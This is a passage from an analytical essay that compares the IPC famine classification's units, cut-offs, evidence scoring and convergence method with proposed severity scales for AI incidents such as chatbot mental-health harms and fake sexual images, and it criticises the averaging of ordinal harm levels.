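An analyst could try to get round this by grading a smaller unit, as reviewers did in Pibor, but a unit made up only of distressed users would be 100 percent affected by definition. IPC analysts avoid that circularity by choosing household groups based on traits such as wealth, livelihood or displacement, and then measuring hunger in them. For chatbots, the equivalent would be groups such as teenagers, people who talk to the chatbot for hours a day, or people with an earlier diagnosis. If 400,000 people in a group of 2 million were seriously harmed, the group would reach 20 percent even if the whole user base was far below that. No published figures show whether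 such a group exists.

Small shares are also harder to measure. The IPC manual gives a formula for the number of households a survey needs:

*n* = *d* × *Z*² × *P* × (1 − *P*) ÷ *D*²

*P* is the expected share, *D* is the acceptable margin of error, and *Z* depends on the confidence level the analyst wants. The factor *d* adjusts for surveying people in clusters. For a share of 20 percent, a margin of 8.5 percentage points, 90 percent confidence and a *d* of 1.5, the required sample is about 90 households. Measuring a share of 0.07 percent to within 0.01 percentage points at the same confidence level would take about 190,000 users, even if they were sampled individually at random.

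A developer can scan far more conversations than that, but its scanning software makes mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, it would raise about 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

Grading single events works no better. Most of the conversations would rate low on their own, and the condition has no start date. A suicide could count as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act if investigators tied it to the chatbot, but the regulator would then receive scattered reports of deaths and learn nothing about the other users. Gomez and colleagues did escalate the case, by treating the whole pattern as one incident. But people use the chatbot in many countries, so the harm will always cross borders and the case will always qualify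 for escalation, which is no more useful than never escalating it.

### Adding up related incidents

One proposed remedy is to group small incidents that share a root cause and grade the group. Gomez and colleagues link incidents that have a technical connection, such as the same model or dataset, if they fall within about 30 days of each other. For incidents in a shared setting, such as companion chatbots or a particular group of users, the window is about 60 days. For similar behaviour in unrelated models, it is about 90 days, because such patterns take longer to notice. The EU's rules for banks use a six-month window.

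The Russian campaign showed a weakness in the framework's time windows. Investigators connected the campaign's parts months or years later, after the windows had closed, and the framework has no way to reopen them. The link was also a common adversary, which isn't one of the three main kinds of link. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it, and most of the incidents left no useful trace in any AI developer's data.

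Assessors also need a way to grade a group of cases once it has been assembled. Gomez and colleagues give two accounts of the chatbot case. In one, it reached only level 3 in several categories and was escalated because of the cross-border question. In the other, the combined severity was 4. The accounts of the Grok images conflict in the same way. Grading was difficult partly because the harm categories they used didn't include psychological harm. The MIT tracker now has a category for it, but assessors still need a method for combining half a million cases.

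The IPC would not combine the incidents in a cluster into a higher level, because it keeps severity separate from magnitude. A cluster is useful for finding a pattern and counting the people harmed, but its grade should still describe how badly they were harmed.

### Watching for a change

The other remedy comes from banking. Banks lose money to fraud every day, so regulators do not treat each loss as an emergency. They watch the usual level and step in when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for standing conditions. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then report a spike, a sustained rise or a breach of a fixed limit. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account of the work, Gomez and Machado ask for rough working definitions now, which researchers could test and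 improve later.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not yet use matching categories. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for signs that the model was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Gomez and colleagues report that the study found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI counts the users who show signs of illness each week, so nobody can tell from the two sets of figures which chatbot is safer.

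Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A rise in its estimate from 0.07 to 0.10 percent could mean 240,000 more people in distress each week or a more sensitive detector. A developer would have to run the old and new methods side by side for a while before anyone could trust the trend.

A tolerance also makes the existing level of harm look normal. If a developer sets the baseline when the harm is already serious, a steady rate will never trigger a report. If the number of users and the number of people harmed both doubled, the rate would stay the same. IPC analysts grade the level itself, so a district can still be classified as in Emergency after three years of the same conditions. An AI scale would need both a grade for how bad conditions are and a trigger for a sudden change.

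### What could replace the area

The IPC's named population, stated period, and estimate of how many people are at each level would carry over to standing conditions. The 20 percent rule would not, because a harm can be serious long before it reaches a fifth of a product's users. An AI scale could publish the full distribution of people across levels and set its triggers by number of people as well as by share. An entry with invented figures might read: "Users of this chatbot aged 13 to 17, March to May: 0.2 percent at level 4, or 6,000 people; 1 percent at level 3, or 30,000 people." Single events such as a data leak or a crash would still get their own grade.

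A product is the easiest substitute for an area, because its developer knows how many users it has and can see what they do. But a developer sees only its own users, so anyone who moves to a rival's chatbot drops out of the figures. A grade's validity period would have to end when the developer changes the model. OpenAI estimated that one update cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent, so a grade from the month before would have been out of date.

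A user group is closer to the IPC's household group, and it could cover several products. Grading by user group would also show differences in who is harmed. Gomez and colleagues found that existing severity scales give the same rating to a sexualised image of a child as to one of an adult. They would rate harm to vulnerable people as more severe. Some developers already estimate users' ages and flag signs of mental illness, but using this information for grading would mean passing on sensitive details about people who have not agreed to it, unless developers shared only totals.

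A jurisdiction, such as a country, is currently the hardest unit to measure. OpenAI's estimates are worldwide totals, not broken down by country, and the reported deaths and hospital admissions come mostly from the United States. But governments can act on a national figure, and hospitals and police can contribute data to it. A national figure also includes people who never used the product. Many of the people in the sexualised images made with Grok may not have had an account, so a survey of its users would have missed them.

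## Where the cut-offs between levels are set

Once IPC analysts have chosen an area and a period, they compare their evidence with a reference table. The table has a column for each phase and a row for each thing they might measure, and each cell gives the values expected in that phase. Research supports some of these values, while others began as round numbers that experts agreed on at a meeting. Specialists still disagree about the values that separate an emergency from a famine.

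### What the table contains

The rows for contributing factors, such as harvests, markets and hazards, mostly contain descriptions. Most of the cut-offs are in the rows for outcomes. First-level outcomes describe households: how much they eat, and what they give up in order to eat. Second-level outcomes describe a whole area: how many children are dangerously thin and how many people die. These are the main cut-offs in the IPC manual of 2021:

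| Phase | Household Hunger Scale | Children with acute malnutrition (weight-for-height) | Deaths per 10,000 people a day | Deaths per 10,000 under-fives a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | under 5 percent | under 0.5 | under 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 to 9.9 percent | under 0.5 | under 1 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 10 to 14.9 percent, or above usual | 0.5 to 0.99 | 1 to 1.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 to 29.9 percent, or far above usual | 1 to 1.99, or over twice the normal rate | 2 to 3.99 |
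| 5 | 5 to 6 | 30 percent or more | 2 or more | 4 or more |

The Household Hunger Scale scores a household from 0 to 6 based on its answers about trouble getting food over the past 30 days. The crude death rate, which is the death rate for people of all ages, usually covers about 90 days and leaves out deaths from injuries. If interviewers visit households with 3,000 members in total and hear of 54 deaths from causes other than injury in 90 days, the rate is 54 ÷ (3,000 × 90) × 10,000 = 2.0 deaths per 10,000 people per day, which is in the range for Famine. With 53 deaths, the rate would be 1.96, in the range for Emergency.

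A rate of 2 means 20 deaths a day in a district of 100,000 people. Ó Gráda (2026) points out in *Reflections on Famine* that a year at that rate would kill more than 7 percent of the population.

Analysts grade livelihood change by category rather than by number, based on the most drastic thing a household did to get food in the past 30 days. Drastic steps include eating the seed meant for next season and selling the last adult female animal. Richer households can look worse on this measure because they still have things to sell.

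### Why some measures stop working at the top

Several of the food measures can't separate the upper phases. The Food Consumption Score measures which kinds of food a household ate in the past week and how often, and its lowest band, "poor", covers both Phase 4 and Phase 5. A diet of two food groups or fewer in the past 24 hours also fits both phases. The reduced Coping Strategies Index counts how often a household fell back on five ways of stretching its food. Its highest cut-off, a score of 19, falls in Phase 3, so it can't separate Phase 3 from the phases above it. The IPC labels such values "non-defining".

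These measures stop distinguishing degrees of hunger once it is severe enough. A household that ate only maize yesterday scores one food group whether it had a full pot or a handful. A household that has been hungry for months may have exhausted its ways of coping, so the IPC considers the coping index most useful early in a crisis.

Only two of the food measures, the Household Hunger Scale and Household Economy Analysis, have a cut-off between Phase 4 (Emergency) and Phase 5 (Catastrophe). Household Economy Analysis compares the food and cash a household can obtain with the minimum it needs to survive. A shortfall of 20 to 50 percent belongs in Phase 4, and a larger one in Phase 5. A survey that used neither measure could show that a district was in serious trouble, but not which of the two phases its people were in.

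### Where the numbers came from

The lower cut-offs for malnutrition come from a 1992 World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Alexandria. Young and Jaspars (2009) traced them there in *Review of Nutrition and Mortality Indicators for the IPC*, which the IPC partners helped to commission. The meeting called a rate under 5 percent acceptable and a rate over 15 percent critical, and chose these terms to help people make decisions. A WHO expert committee adopted the levels in 1995 and other agencies followed, but nobody had validated them by 2009.

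The IPC's founders set the famine cut-off at 30 percent malnutrition, a point between the levels for famine and severe famine in *Famine Intensity and Magnitude Scales* (2004). That paper, by Paul Howe and Stephen Devereux, proposed a scale from 0 to 5 that combined malnutrition, deaths and the ways people were coping. Its famine conditions began at 20 percent malnutrition and 1 death per 10,000 people a day.

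The death-rate cut-offs originated in work on refugee camps. In 1990 Toole and Waldman reviewed the health of refugees and displaced people and suggested that 1 death per 10,000 people a day marks an emergency. That was about double the normal rate in sub-Saharan Africa at the time, 0.44. A year later Hakewill and Moren proposed a fuller set of levels, in which a rate above 2 meant an emergency out of control and a rate above 5 meant famine. The IPC set its famine cut-off at 2. According to Young and Jaspars, the IPC manual attributed this choice to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) but left the source out of its reference list.

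Young and Jaspars recommended raising the famine cut-off to 5 deaths per 10,000 people a day, a rate that would kill about 18 percent of a population in a year. The IPC kept it at 2. Experts have proposed cut-offs of 1, 2 and 5, and the choice greatly affects which crises count as famines. Famine specialist Alex de Waal argues in the World Peace Foundation's *Can we Compare Famines?* that most crises now in Phase 4 would qualify on Howe and Devereux's scale.

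In *Retrospective determination of whether famine existed in Niger, 2005*, Reza, Tomczyk and colleagues (2008) applied Howe and Devereux's scale to a survey of about 4,000 households. They concluded that most regions had been in a food crisis and some had come close to famine. In Agadez, 22 percent of caregivers had turned to survival strategies, such as selling land or moving the whole household, but the death rate was 0.2, the lowest of any region. Howe and Devereux had not specified how many people must use survival strategies before an area is in famine, a gap that the IPC's 20 percent rule fills.

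The Niger figures would also fall in different phases of the current IPC table. The national rate for all ages was 0.4 deaths per 10,000 a day, in the range for Phases 1 and 2, while the rate for children under five was 1.7, in the range for Phase 3. The table's cut-offs assume that young children die at about twice the rate of the whole population, but in Niger they died at about four times that rate.

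The general link between malnutrition and death has better support. A study of 42 refugee camps found that death rates were 12 times higher in camps where 20 percent of children were wasted (too thin for their height) than in camps where under 5 percent were. Where 40 percent were wasted, death rates were 40 times higher. A later analysis of surveys from the early 1990s found that 10 percent wasting was associated with about 1 death per 10,000 people a day. On the IPC table, Phase 3 starts at 10 percent wasting, but Phase 4 starts at a death rate of 1 per 10,000 a day. Young and Jaspars preferred the term "reference level" to "threshold", because "threshold" suggests that something changes suddenly at that point.

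### Two ways to measure a thin child

Weight-for-height is the standard measure of acute malnutrition. Survey staff compare a child's weight with that of healthy children of the same height. A child counts as malnourished if their weight is more than two standard deviations below the healthy median, or if they have the swelling that severe malnutrition can cause. About 2.5 percent of children in the healthy comparison group weigh that little, so an area at the famine cut-off of 30 percent has about 12 times the normal share.

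The alternative is to measure the upper arm with a tape. A child under five whose arm measures less than 125 millimetres around counts as malnourished. The tape is quick and needs no scales, which helps in places that survey teams can barely reach.

Arm circumference and weight-for-height often identify different children. An arm thickens by about 2 centimetres between the ages of one and five, but the 125-millimetre limit stays the same. A thin one-year-old might measure 122 millimetres and an equally thin four-year-old 135, and only the younger child would count as malnourished. Arm measurements can also identify far fewer malnourished children than weight-for-height does among people with long limbs and short trunks, such as East African herders. The IPC estimates that the two methods usually agree in only 40 to 50 percent of cases.

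A 30 percent cut-off for malnutrition measured by arm circumference would miss areas that weight-for-height would place in famine. The IPC's ranges for arm circumference are under 5 percent, 5 to 9.9, 10 to 14.9, and 15 or more. There are four ranges for five phases, and analysts have to interpret them using what they know about how the two measures relate locally.

The IPC acknowledges that no global thresholds exist for the arm measure and credits its ranges to research by the CDC and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. These ranges closely match levels that the Somali unit where the IPC began had already set by dividing its own survey results into four equal groups. According to the World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Famine in Gaza?*, analysts have used the arm measure to classify famines in South Sudan and Sudan. In 2025 the 15 percent cut-off was disputed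 in the case of Gaza.

Young and Jaspars thought arm circumference was unlikely to be a good indicator of food insecurity. As hunger deepens, wasting rises fastest among older children, whom this measure tends to miss. Arm circumference is the best predictor of which children will die, but partly because it selects the youngest, who are more likely to die anyway.

### The argument over a fixed death rate

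In *Rethinking current famine classification*, a letter to *The Lancet*, de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey criticise the death-rate cut-off, arguing that the IPC designed it for rural African settings. To reach 2 per 10,000 a day, deaths would have to rise six- or sevenfold in rural Somalia or South Sudan, but more than twentyfold in Gaza, where the normal rate was below 0.1.

The historical test is the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, a famine in the German-occupied western Netherlands. In March 1945, infants in the major cities were dying at about 3.4 per 10,000 a day, four times the pre-war rate. The rate among children aged one to four had risen sevenfold, but only to 0.5. Both rates were below the famine cut-off of 4 for children under five. If infants made up a fifth of the under-fives, the combined rate would have been about 1.1, near the bottom of the range for Crisis.

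This doesn't quite prove that the IPC's rules would have missed the famine, because the IPC would also accept a rate of 2 for people of all ages, which the letter doesn't report. The letter's evidence on timing is stronger. Dutch rations fell below 1,500 calories a day three months before deaths began to rise, so a system that relies on death rates will recognise a famine late. De Zwarte and colleagues would add earlier signs such as birth weight. Babies whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy were 300 grams lighter than those born before the famine.

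The IPC table already allows for a low normal death rate up to Phase 4, but not in Phase 5. A crude death rate above twice the normal level is enough for Phase 4 (Emergency), so Gaza would have entered that phase at about 0.2 deaths per 10,000 people per day.

The letter seems to have drawn no published reply so far, but the epidemiologists Checchi and Roberts had already argued against relative cut-offs. Young and Jaspars report their argument that a relative standard is unfair to places where many people die in normal times. Under such a standard, deaths in Darfur would have to reach five or six times the level that counts as an emergency in Europe. Checchi and Roberts held that humanitarian aid should reduce absolute suffering.

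I think a rule that accepted either a fixed death rate or a large multiple of the normal rate would meet both objections. It would make famine easier to recognise in a place like Gaza without making it harder to recognise in Darfur. Somebody would still have to choose the multiple, and war often makes the current death rate hard to measure, whichever cut-off applies.

In colonial India in the 1880s, officials treated a 40 percent rise in the price of the cheapest staple as one warning sign of famine. The IPC reference table has no cut-off for food prices, although IPC analysts use price trends as indirect evidence. The economic historian Ó Gráda would give prices more weight, but goes too far in criticising the IPC for ignoring them.

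### What AI harms lack

Anyone drafting a similar table for AI would have much less data to work with. Some of the famine cut-offs are arbitrary, but agencies had measured the underlying quantities in much the same way in hundreds of surveys and knew roughly what was normal. Few AI incidents are on record, and developers hold most of the data on how people use their products. Gomez and colleagues expect that reliable baselines will require sustained data collection, probably pooled across developers.

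Some AI harms have a normal rate to compare with. A regulator could compare deaths per mile in self-driving cars with deaths per mile under human drivers, much as IPC analysts compare a death rate with its usual level. This doesn't work for harms that barely existed before. Until recently, almost nobody could turn a stranger's holiday photo into a sexual image in seconds, so the normal rate is close to zero and doubling it means very little. Gaza's normal death rate is low, which causes a milder version of the same problem.

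Regulators can set cut-offs by judgement. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, sets them at 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, 24 hours of disruption, two member states and 100,000 euros. A bank can check these within a day or so. Most of them measure magnitude, meaning how far a failure spreads, so they would be little help in grading how badly a chatbot or a fake image had hurt someone.

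### Comparing unlike harms

The Grok images of 2026 show why it is hard to put different harms on one scale. When Gomez and colleagues rated the case against the detailed descriptions in the MIT scale, it reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The main harms were distress and loss of dignity, and the scale's descriptions fit neither well. The severity test requires level 4, and the case passed only when the assessors considered all the images together, so the number of victims raised the grade.

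On the IPC table, several indicators at Phase 3 do not add up to Phase 4. Poor diets, thin children and a raised death rate are signs of one condition, so when all of them indicate Phase 3, analysts become more confident in Phase 3. In an AI incident, distress, loss of privacy and a damaged reputation are separate harms. A person who suffers all three is probably worse off than a person who suffers one, so there is a case for adding them up, but nobody has worked out how many level 3 harms should count as level 4.

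The IPC puts some unlike harms at the same level. Phase 4, for example, covers both a household that goes hungry and one that avoids hunger only by selling its land. Both harms affect whether the household can go on feeding itself. Household Economy Analysis combines food, income and assets in one calculation, as a share of what the household needs to survive. An AI scale would need a similar question that applies to different kinds of harm.

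One option is to set the cut-offs by how much of a person's normal life the harm takes away. The row below illustrates this with invented cut-offs that nobody has tested.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the daily life of the person harmed (illustration) | carries on as usual | loses up to 7 days of work, study or other normal activity | loses 8 to 90 days | loses more than 90 days, or nearly dies | dies, or can never return to normal activity |

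A girl who stays away from school for three weeks because classmates are sharing a fake image of her would be at level 3, as would a pedestrian who misses six weeks of work after a self-driving car breaks their leg. A customer whom a faulty billing system overcharges by three dollars would be at level 1, even if the system overcharged a million others by the same amount.

The row fails for a woman who never learns that fake images of her are circulating. She loses no days, so she would be at level 1, although the person who made the images has clearly wronged her. A second row for violations of rights could cover her, but the designers would then have to decide which violations are as bad as losing three months of normal life. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons involve value judgements.

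The data would also be hard to collect. People miss work and school for many reasons, so a survey would need to compare those harmed with a similar group who were not. If it asked only about the past 30 days, as the Household Hunger Scale does, everyone who had lost the whole month would give the same answer. It therefore could not separate level 3 from level 4, just as a poor Food Consumption Score cannot separate Emergency from Catastrophe.

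## How conflicting and incomplete evidence becomes one level

The reference table gives a phase for each measurement, but measurements from one district often fall in different phases. Families' diets may fit Emergency while the death rate fits Stressed, and one of the surveys may be from last year. IPC analysts reach a single phase by a method they call convergence of evidence. They score each piece of evidence for reliability, compare it with the table, look for reasons why the pieces disagree, and agree, without using a formula, on the phase that best fits all of them. They also write down the evidence against their conclusion and why they discounted it.

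### Direct and indirect evidence

The IPC counts a measurement as direct evidence if its reference table lists the indicator, as it does for the Household Hunger Scale and the death rate. Everything else that bears on hunger is indirect evidence, including rainfall, grain prices, blocked roads and the number of meals people eat in a day. Indirect evidence has no worldwide cut-offs, so analysts have to interpret it locally. In one example from the manual, a maize harvest of 185 tonnes was more than double the previous year's 81 tonnes but less than a quarter of the 777 tonnes of 2012, so whether it looked good or bad depended on the year of comparison.

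Direct evidence is more useful for estimating how many people are in each phase. If 35 percent of households have a poor Food Consumption Score, analysts can start from that figure, but they can't work out how many families went hungry from a 60 percent rise in food prices. Indirect evidence, however, is available more often and usually for smaller areas.

Analysts give the most weight to food consumption and livelihood change. They can use malnutrition and deaths to support or question a phase but not to override the food evidence, because disease and poor health care also cause both. Famine is the exception, since food consumption, malnutrition and deaths must all pass their cut-offs.

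### Scoring each piece

Each piece of evidence gets a reliability score based on how sound the method was and how well the result describes the present.

| | Describes current conditions | Inferred from earlier conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Good method | R2 | R1+ |
| Limited method | R1+ | R1− |

A household survey has a good method if it covers at least 25 clusters (groups of neighbouring households) or at least 150 households sampled individually. A limited method needs at least five clusters and 90 households. For a telephone survey to score as good, more than 75 percent of households in the area must also own a working phone, because people without phones tend to be poorer. Survey evidence counts as current if interviewers collected it in the same season, since diets before and after a harvest can differ greatly. Analysts may use results from another season if they are no more than six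 months old, or 12 months in places with one harvest a year, but the score drops.

Evidence weaker than R1 is R0. The manual's example is a report from people who saw dry fields while on holiday in the district two months earlier. Analysts may use R0 evidence to explain other findings, but in ordinary classifications it doesn't count towards the minimum evidence they need.

Two analysts could still score the same evidence differently. The manual gives field trip reports as a typical case of R0, yet one of its examples, an Oxfam officer's report on a two-day field trip, is scored R1+. The IPC also acknowledges that biased sampling or careless measurement can make a survey wrong even when it covers enough households. It has no worldwide standards for those faults and leaves analysts to judge them.

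The scores then determine an evidence level, which the IPC prints on the map as one, two or three stars.

| Evidence level | Direct evidence on food or livelihoods | Other evidence, at R1 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (one star) | one piece at R1+ | four pieces |
| Medium (two stars) | two pieces at R1, or one at R2 | five pieces |
| High (three stars) | two pieces at R2 | six pieces |

With one-star evidence, analysts can classify an area but can't publish how many people are in each phase. Areas with less than one-star evidence appear in grey and unanalysed areas in white, so readers can't mistake missing evidence for Phase 1.

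The stars depend on the amount and quality of the evidence, regardless of whether it agrees. An area with eight reliable but contradictory pieces of evidence can have three stars. The contradiction appears only in the written explanation, which most people who look at the map probably won't read.

### Two districts with conflicting evidence

Conflicting evidence is normal. The IPC cites a study that found only a moderate correlation between common measures of food consumption. The IPC manual describes how analysts handled one such conflict in Tete, Mozambique, in 2016.

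A survey in Tete found that 44 percent of households had a poor Food Consumption Score and another 42 percent had a borderline score. A poor score fits Phase 4 or 5, and the 20 percent rule requires only a fifth of the population, so the scores alone put Tete in Emergency. The analysts classified it as Phase 3, Crisis, for these reasons:

- In November 2013, in a normal year, 13 percent of households already had a poor score and 31 percent a borderline one.
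- A household that eats cereals or tubers with vegetables every day, and nothing else, gets a poor score. People in Tete traditionally rely on such a diet in the lean season, so the score probably exaggerated the problem.
- Only 33 percent of households were using crisis or emergency measures to get food, and fewer than 10 percent were using emergency ones.
- None of the evidence on contributing factors fitted Phase 4.

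The comparison with 2013 would not have been enough by itself. Subtracting the usual 13 percent from the 44 percent would have left 31 percent, still well above 20 percent. The classification depended on the judgement that a plain diet was not the same as a large food gap, and the evidence on coping supported that judgement.

Another example in the manual concerns an unnamed area in conflict, where analysts made the opposite choice.

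| Measure | Households in Phase 4 or worse |
|---|---|
| Household Dietary Diversity Score | 40 percent |
| Food Consumption Score | 29 percent |
| One meal a day or fewer | 27 percent |
| Household Hunger Scale | 26 percent |
| Livelihood coping | 13 percent |
| Analysts' final estimate | 25 percent |

Few households here were using emergency measures either, but the analysts discounted that finding, reasoning that families had little left to sell after about three years of crisis. Their estimate of 25 percent put the area in Emergency.

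The analysts also had to decide how many people were in Phase 5. The Household Hunger Scale put 18 percent of households in that phase, two points short of the share needed for famine. The analysts settled on 5 percent because the other evidence didn't suggest a catastrophe on that scale. They based the 5 percent partly on relief workers' accounts of one displaced group, which made up 5 to 10 percent of the population.

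Both decisions are defensible, but low use of emergency measures counted against Emergency in Tete and was explained away in the conflict area. A team that already had a phase in mind could probably find a reason to discount whichever indicator pointed to a different one. The main protection against this is a written record, in which analysts have to list each piece of evidence with its source, date and score, then summarise what supports the phase, what contradicts it and why they set the contradictory evidence aside. An outsider can then challenge a particular step, such as the claim that families had nothing left to sell.

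### Reaching consensus

Small groups of analysts often make the preliminary classifications, and the whole team then debates them. The team agrees at the start whether consensus requires full agreement or a majority, and how it will report dissent.

An organisation that still disagrees can reject the result, and the team may pass its minority view on to decision-makers. If the dispute is about Phase 4, the dissenters can ask for an external review of their alternative analysis. Reporting the disagreement helps readers because the map looks the same whether everyone accepted a phase or two agencies rejected it.

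### Famine on solid and on reasonable evidence

Famine has stricter evidence rules than the other phases, and they differ for its two labels. These are the manual's requirements for a current classification, with the newer names from an IPC fact sheet of 2025 in brackets:

| | Famine (solid evidence) | Famine Likely (reasonable evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes covered | all three, with direct evidence at R2 | at least two, with direct evidence at R1 or a permitted substitute |
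| Food and livelihoods | surveys, or in some cases inference | surveys or inference |
| Malnutrition | weight-for-height only | weight-for-height or arm circumference |
| Deaths | representative surveys | older or less representative surveys, hospital records, community monitoring |
| Other evidence | four pieces at R1 | four pieces at R1 |

Inference means estimating how many households are in Phase 5 without measuring their diets. Analysts need at least four pieces of evidence and two of three methods: translating local indicators into IPC phases, extending findings from a similar place or time, and reasoning from causes to effects, for instance from a siege and an empty market to hunger.

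The rule on when inference can support a full Famine classification is unclear. A note in the manual allows it if there is direct evidence on deaths *and* malnutrition, but the main text says deaths *or* malnutrition. Under the looser wording, analysts could classify a famine with direct evidence on only one of the three outcomes.

The cut-offs stay the same when the evidence is weaker. Hospital records and arm measurements used to support a Famine Likely classification must still reach the famine values in the reference table.

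When a survey finds a death rate below 2 for all ages but above 4 for young children, analysts can still classify a famine if the 95 percent confidence interval for the all-ages rate includes 2. This interval is the range of true rates that fit the survey's result, given that the survey covered only a sample.

Suppose interviewers visit households with 3,000 members and hear of 43 deaths in 90 days, a rate of 1.6 per 10,000 people per day. A rough calculation that allows for surveying people in clusters gives an interval from 1.0 to 2.2. Because that interval includes the famine threshold of 2, the survey could support a famine classification if the rate for young children was above 4. A survey four times as large that found the same rate would have an interval from 1.3 to 1.9 and could not. The smaller survey qualifies because it is less precise. This is a reasonable way to avoid missing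 a famine, but it holds precise surveys to a stricter standard than imprecise ones.

### Why the weaker label is not a milder famine

Slides from an IPC presentation describe the difference between Famine and Famine with reasonable evidence: "Severity and magnitude are the same, confidence in findings differ". According to the World Peace Foundation (2025), about 80,000 people in South Sudan were in Phase 5 in early 2017, when reviewers classified Leer and Mayendit counties as in Famine. The count was higher in December 2020, at about 92,000, when the finding for Pibor was Famine with reasonable evidence.

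Famine and the weaker label, Famine Likely, both call for immediate, large-scale action, and Famine Likely adds an urgent request for more data. In the IPC manual, the aim of action under Famine is to halt widespread deaths, but under Famine Likely it is to "halt the likelihood of widespread deaths", a softer wording that makes the deaths sound like a future possibility.

An AI scale could easily repeat the mistake. If a grader writes "possible severe harm", a reader can't tell whether the harm was severe but the evidence was weak, or the harm could have become severe but didn't. Writing "severe harm, weak evidence" makes the first meaning clear.

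### Places that surveyors cannot reach

When war or disaster keeps survey teams out, the IPC lets analysts classify an area on R0 evidence if they follow rules for collecting it. They can fly in for a few hours by helicopter, measure the arms of people who have just fled, count graves, and read hospital records. They must allow for the length of the journey, because a child who has walked for a week may be thinner than those who stayed behind. Results from one village or camp apply only to places like it, and a claim about a whole district needs evidence from at least three sites.

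An ordinary phase requires R0 evidence on two of the three outcomes, and famine requires it on all three. Analysts also need two pieces of R1 evidence from the current season. They can't publish population tables, and the classification is valid only for a short time.

Without these rules, an army could prevent a famine classification by refusing to let surveyors in. But the rules also mean that the label "Famine" can rest on very different evidence. Where surveyors can work, analysts with R1 evidence on all three outcomes can say only Famine Likely, while R0 evidence can be enough for Famine in places surveyors can't reach. A special symbol on the map marks areas with limited access, so readers have to notice the symbol as well as the label. The 2025 dispute over Gaza also concerned the strength of such evidence.

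### Using a formula instead

Some crisis scales combine evidence by formula. *INFORM Severity Index* (Poljanšek, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised method for an index that compares humanitarian crises worldwide. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the revision with ACAPS, a humanitarian analysis group. The index's users include the Commission's aid department, the UK's foreign office and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies.

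The index has three dimensions: the impact of the crisis, the conditions of the people affected, and its complexity. Complexity covers factors that make a crisis harder to deal with, such as the intensity of conflict. Each dimension has several core indicators, which the method converts to a common scale, using a minimum and maximum for each, and combines into one score. The revision moves the final score to a scale from 0 to 10 to match INFORM's other products.

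Combining the dimensions means deciding how much each one counts. In an invented example, conditions count for half of the score and the other two dimensions for a quarter each. A crisis that scores 8 for conditions and 4 for each of the others gets 6. A crisis that scores 4 for conditions and 8 for each of the others also gets 6, although its people are only half as badly off. Someone has to choose one set of weights for both droughts and wars, and most readers will see only the final score.

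A formula does have advantages. Anyone with the same data gets the same score, and nobody has to bring 20 analysts together to update it. Researchers can also test how the scores respond when the method's assumptions change. Poljanšek and colleagues ran such an audit and report that the index is robust overall. That is reassuring about the arithmetic, but this kind of audit can't establish that the score matches how badly people are suffering, because there is no independent measure to compare it with.

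In Tete, the two main figures were 44 percent of households with poor diets and fewer than 10 percent using emergency measures. Their average is between 22 and 27 percent, which is enough for Phase 4, but it doesn't account for the plain diet many people there eat in normal years. For the conflict area, the average of the five measures is 27 percent, close to the analysts' 25. So a formula may do well when the measures have ordinary faults, but it will fail where one measure is misleading for a local reason that only someone who knows the area would recognise.

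INFORM, like the IPC, reports confidence separately from severity. Alongside the severity score, it publishes a Reliability index based on how trustworthy and recent the data are and how much is missing. It doesn't lower a crisis's severity score to signal that the data are poor.

### Why severity levels cannot simply be averaged

Most AI severity scales produce ordered labels. Averaging those labels to see which kind of harm is worst assumes that the levels are equally far apart. *AI Harmonics* gives an example with minor inconvenience at 1, financial loss at 2 and bodily harm at 3. People would probably agree on that order, but they would disagree about whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

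Averaging levels can produce a very large error. In an invented example, two sets of ten incidents are graded by the physical harm levels in the Delphi study. In set A, all ten are at level 3, which means 1 to 99 casualties each. In set B, seven are at level 2, with injuries but no deaths, and three are at level 5, with more than a million deaths each. The average is 3.0 for A and 2.9 for B, so A looks slightly worse, although it has at most 990 casualties and B has more than three million deaths.

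*AI Harmonics* proposes an index, AIH, that is meant to use only the order of the levels. Giudici and colleagues, several of whom also wrote that paper, applied it to the MIT tracker's ratings. They also warn that the labels don't justify treating the distances between levels as equal, but a short calculation shows that AIH treats them as equal too.

Number the levels from 1 to *m*, starting with the lowest, and let *f*ₖ be the share of incidents at level *k*. The index plots the cumulative share of incidents against *k* ÷ *m* and takes the area under the line. Each level adds a strip of width *f*ₖ with an average height of (2*k* − 1) ÷ 2*m*. Adding up the strips gives:

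AIH = (average level number − ½) ÷ *m*

So the index is the ordinary average of the level numbers, rescaled. The published figures fit this formula. The tracker's ratings run from 0 to 5, so there are six levels, and a rating of 1 is level 2. If every incident had a rating of 1, the index would be (2 − ½) ÷ 6 = 0.25. The paper reports 0.2499 for direct environmental harm, almost all of which is rated 1. For malicious content it reports 0.3588, which corresponds to an average rating of about 1.65. Using *k* ÷ *m* for the height spaces the levels equally.

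*AI Harmonics* comes close to saying this when it describes the index as a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, a cybersecurity measure that averages ranks. The ranking of harms may still be useful, but it is no safer than any other average. The study of self-driving incidents described earlier weighted its four levels 1, 3, 10 and 50. Those weights are also assumptions, but readers can see them and try others.

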